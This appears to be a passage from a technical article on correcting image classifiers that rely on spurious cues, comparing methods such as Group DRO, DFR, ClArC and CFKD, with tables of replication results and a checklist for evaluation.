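Removing the grass cue helps a model recognize cows on sand but makes it worse at recognizing cows whose heads are hidden, because the model never learned to use legs, and grass had partly made up for that. Khani and Liang found that such losses can occur even in balanced data, where the cue is equally common with every label, and that removing one cue can make a model more susceptible to others. They also showed that a form of self-training, in which a model labels additional data to train its successor, can remove a spurious feature without lowering overall accuracy.

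A developer needs to test the corrected network on ordinary images as well as on those with the shortcut. Projecting out an artifact direction with P-ClArC lowered one skin classifier's performance on images without artifacts by 22 percentage points.

### Scores and probes inside the network

A lower TCAV score after a correction may only mean that the network now encodes the concept along a different vector. Suppose a network computes its cow score as *a*₁ + 3*a*₂, where *a*₁ is cow shape and *a*₂ is grass, and a developer penalises sensitivity along the grass vector (0, 1, 0). If the earlier layers keep training, they can begin to encode grass in a third activation, and the cow score can become *a*₁ + 3*a*₃. Sensitivity along the old vector is now 0, although grass affects the output as much as before. A grass vector recomputed from the new activations would be (0, 0, 1), and the sensitivity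 along it would be 3.

The TCAV score also may not change after a successful correction, because it doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the weight on grass falls from 3 to 0.03, the score stays at 1. If the weight then falls slightly, to −0.03, the score drops to 0.

A probe, which is a classifier trained to detect the concept from the activations, measures only encoding, so it can detect the background in a network that no longer relies on it. It can also miss a concept that the network still uses. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish five levels of monitoring, each of which allows more of the original detector to change:

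1. Reuse the original linear probe.
2. Train a new linear probe on the same layer.
3. Train a nonlinear probe on that layer.
4. Look for the concept in a different layer.
5. Have a separate model examine the input or output.

In their LEACE experiment, for example, the original probe and a new linear probe both largely failed to detect the background, but a nonlinear probe still detected it. The fifth level doesn't show what the network encodes, because a separate model can recognise the background on its own.

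A probe's failure at the last layer is better evidence that a correction worked than a failure at an earlier layer. When Fel and colleagues retrained networks at the last layer with their most accurate penalties, neither the original probe nor a new nonlinear one could detect the background. The nonlinear probe was more powerful than the part of the network that turned the layer's activations into an answer, so that part probably couldn't use the background either. A check made immediately after an update to the penalised direction may be too favourable, because sensitivity to the background dropped at each update but could grow again before the next one.

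### Group DRO and last-layer retraining

Two widely used corrections need no explanation of the network. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues studied in 2019, looks for the weights that minimise

max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*)

Group DRO uses all groups at every training step and gives more weight to those that have had high losses, because always training on the worst group alone would be unstable. A network can still memorise a small group, so Group DRO also needs strong weight decay or early stopping. An optional adjustment adds *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* images. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.05 for the 490 cows on grass and 0.32 for the 10 cows on sand, so training concentrates on the small group.

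Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2022 as deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only the network's final layer, using a set with equal numbers of images from each group. Grass doesn't predict the label in such a set, so in the toy model *a*₁ + 3*a*₂, retraining can lower the weight of grass and raise the weight of cow shape. This can't help if the earlier layers don't encode the shape. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen before. In their experiments, a set a quarter the size of the training data gave results similar to Group DRO's.

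Neither method depends on an accurate concept vector or on an image generator changing the right feature. Both have few settings to tune, and DFR takes only a few passes through a small set of images. Their main disadvantage is needing group labels, so someone must know the shortcut, and every group must contain some images. But P-ClArC and RR-ClArC also need images labelled for the cue. An explanation can supply missing group labels. For example, Kim, Mo and colleagues used keywords to form groups and then applied Group DRO.

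### The 2026 replication

Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO and DFR with three explanation-based corrections on five datasets. The three corrections were P-ClArC, RR-ClArC (which penalises sensitivity to a concept vector) and CFKD (which retrains on altered images that a teacher has labelled).

| Dataset | What the network should recognise | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
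| CelebA Smiling | A smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer metastases in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets came in two versions with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut appeared in half of one class's images and 2% of the other's. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural correlation and all 1,507 images, for nine settings in total.

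For each setting, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 from scratch and applied every correction to it. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network classified 99% of the validation images correctly but only 9.2% of the worst group in the test set. The next table gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. All methods that need group labels were given the true labels.

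| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
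| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
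| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings and the highest worst-group accuracy in four. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause of the drop. The altered tissue images looked plausible, but only an expert could have judged whether they were realistic and correctly labelled.

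Average and worst-group accuracy can also move in opposite directions. On symmetric Smiling, Group DRO raised average accuracy by five points but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%, a drop that a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

Squares allowed an unusually complete check because each image depends mainly on two numbers, the square's brightness and the background's, so the researchers could plot the network's prediction for every combination. A perfect classifier's prediction would depend only on the square's brightness. The boundary between the two predictions was close to this ideal after CFKD but irregular after Group DRO. On symmetric Squares, the network had also become less accurate on the majority groups after Group DRO.

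### How fair the comparison was

The replication is not an independent test of CFKD, because Bender devised the method with colleagues in 2023 and Delzer co-authored a later paper on it.

CFKD also had an advantage over the other methods. Its teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a second network trained on a version of the data with equally sized groups, which removed the spurious correlation. CFKD therefore didn't need group labels, while DFR and Group DRO had eight images from each minority group. A fairer comparison would give those two methods the teacher's training images too, or replace the teacher with a person. That person would have to review four altered images for each training and validation image, or 4,000 in most settings.

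DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender, to give every method the same data, retrained the last layer on 32 of the original training images. In most settings the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, and the network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly. DFR had the second-highest average accuracy and the best worst-group accuracy there, though small differences mean little with only about 150 test images. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, because it normally trains a network from the start instead of repairing one that has already fitted the data.

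If a minority group has two validation images, a network's accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If errors are independent, a network that recognises 40% of the group gets both images right 16% of the time. Among 20 such networks, about three would score 100% by luck. Lucky scores are a particular problem for RR-ClArC and P-ClArC because both methods require a search over many settings. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC worked best on the test images at the sixth layer, but the first layer looked best on the validation images.

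### When SpRAy supplied the group labels

True group labels are rarely available, so the researchers repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. They got usable labels in five of the nine settings. The table gives the label accuracy for the worst group, followed by average and worst-group accuracy after each correction. CFKD doesn't use these labels, so its results stay the same.

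| Setting | Lowest label accuracy | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 81.8 | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 98.4 | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20.0 | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 64.5 | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
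| Follicles | 63.4 | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images into the group of unsmiling people with an opaque watermark, but only six of them belonged there. On asymmetric Camelyon17, every correction except DFR lowered accuracy on the worst group compared with the uncorrected network. RR-ClArC made the Follicles network worse on both measures.

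Some of these changes have little to do with label quality. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.6% to 75.2%, probably because model selection was unstable. A 20-point gap between two methods in one setting may therefore be partly luck, but luck is less likely to explain CFKD's lead across so many settings.

Even these labels required a lot of human help. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers plotted how similar the heatmaps were and marked the groups by hand. They already knew what the shortcut was, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same labels.

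In two cases, SpRAy grouped images by something other than the planned shortcut. Some Camelyon17 images, all from one class, had a black bar across them. In CelebA Blond, the groups often followed the background colour. These may have been unplanned shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels for them and did not investigate further. A correction for gender or colour cast could have left such a cue in place, and the group accuracies would not have revealed it.

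### How much of the cue's influence remains

*Inference Dynamics*, an unreviewed paper from 2026, measures a cue's remaining influence on the score. It also examines how late in the network a correction can still remove that influence. The method needs an image *x* and a matched copy without the cue:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at every layer.
2. At one layer, replace the original image's activations at the cue's location with those from the copy.
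3. Let the rest of the network compute the score.
4. Repeat this separately for each layer.

The withdrawability of the cue at layer *l* is

*W*ₗ = (*z* − *z*ₗ) ÷ (*z* − *z*₀)

where *z* is the original score of the predicted class, *z*₀ its score for the copy, and *z*ₗ its score after the replacement. Suppose a waterbird scores 8 on water and 3 without the water. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 3.5, *W* is 4.5 ÷ 5 = 0.9. If a replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.5, *W* is 0.1.

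The paper calls it evidence lock-in when *W* falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers. Lock-in occurred for 86% to 93% of the image and cue pairs tested on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, typically about 60% of the way through the network. By then, the cue's effect had spread to activations elsewhere in the image. The best correction before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than the best one after it.

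"Lock-in" means only that the cue's original location no longer controls its effect. A method that changes activations everywhere, such as a penalty on a direction, may still remove the effect after lock-in. In vision transformers, lock-in is also partly a result of how it is measured. These models usually classify an image from a global token, a set of activations not tied to any image location, and the replacement does not include that token's activations. At the last layer, *W* must therefore be zero if the answer depends only on the global token.

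The proposed correction, Evidence Reset, chooses a layer for each image and reconstructs the activations there as if the cue were absent. The researchers compared it with other methods using a cue residual, where lower is better. The residual is the distance between the corrected prediction and the cue-free one, divided by the same distance before correction.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, residual | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, residual |
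|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| DFR | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | not reported | not reported | 72.1% | 0.60 |
| Cue removed from the image | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

Group DRO and DFR reached high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but much of the background's influence remained. They resemble the classifier that counted grass as evidence of a cow but still recognised every clear cow. The remaining influence is unsurprising for DFR, which changes only the last layer.

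The exact residuals are less convincing. By the paper's definition, an uncorrected network should have a residual of 1, but the table lists 0.89 and 0.92. Removing the cue from the image should bring the residual close to 0, but the residuals are still 0.36 and 0.41. One possible reason is that the cue-free prediction depends on what replaces the cue, since an image of a bird still needs a background. Evidence Reset also has an advantage because its training objective rewards matching the cue-free predictions.

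The method needs matched images, so it works only for cues that someone can locate and remove cleanly. This is easy on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, whose images are composites, but difficult for a drain that crosses a lung. Scanner noise isn't confined to one region that could be replaced. Evidence Reset needs the matched copies only for training but still needs a mask of the cue for each new image.

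### A checklist

A developer can combine these checks so that each one covers a known failure of another.

| Check | Failure that it covers |
|---|---|
| Measure accuracy in each group | Overall accuracy rewards the shortcut |
| Form groups from several cues at once | Worst-group accuracy for one cue misses a second shortcut that has grown stronger |
| Test on images from a new source | Group accuracy covers only cues that someone has listed |
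| Change the cue in several ways and compare scores as well as answers | A shortcut may also work at the new source, and correct answers can hide its remaining influence |
| Test on unedited photographs without the cue | A network may react to traces of the editing, and edits to the cue don't show whether the correction harmed other features |
| Compute a new concept vector before repeating TCAV | The concept may have moved away from the old vector |
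| Train a nonlinear probe, and look in later layers | A new linear vector misses a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly |
| Change the cue again if a probe still detects it | A probe measures encoding, not reliance |
| Repeat the correction from several training runs, and test on many images per group | A few validation images can make a poor correction look good by luck |
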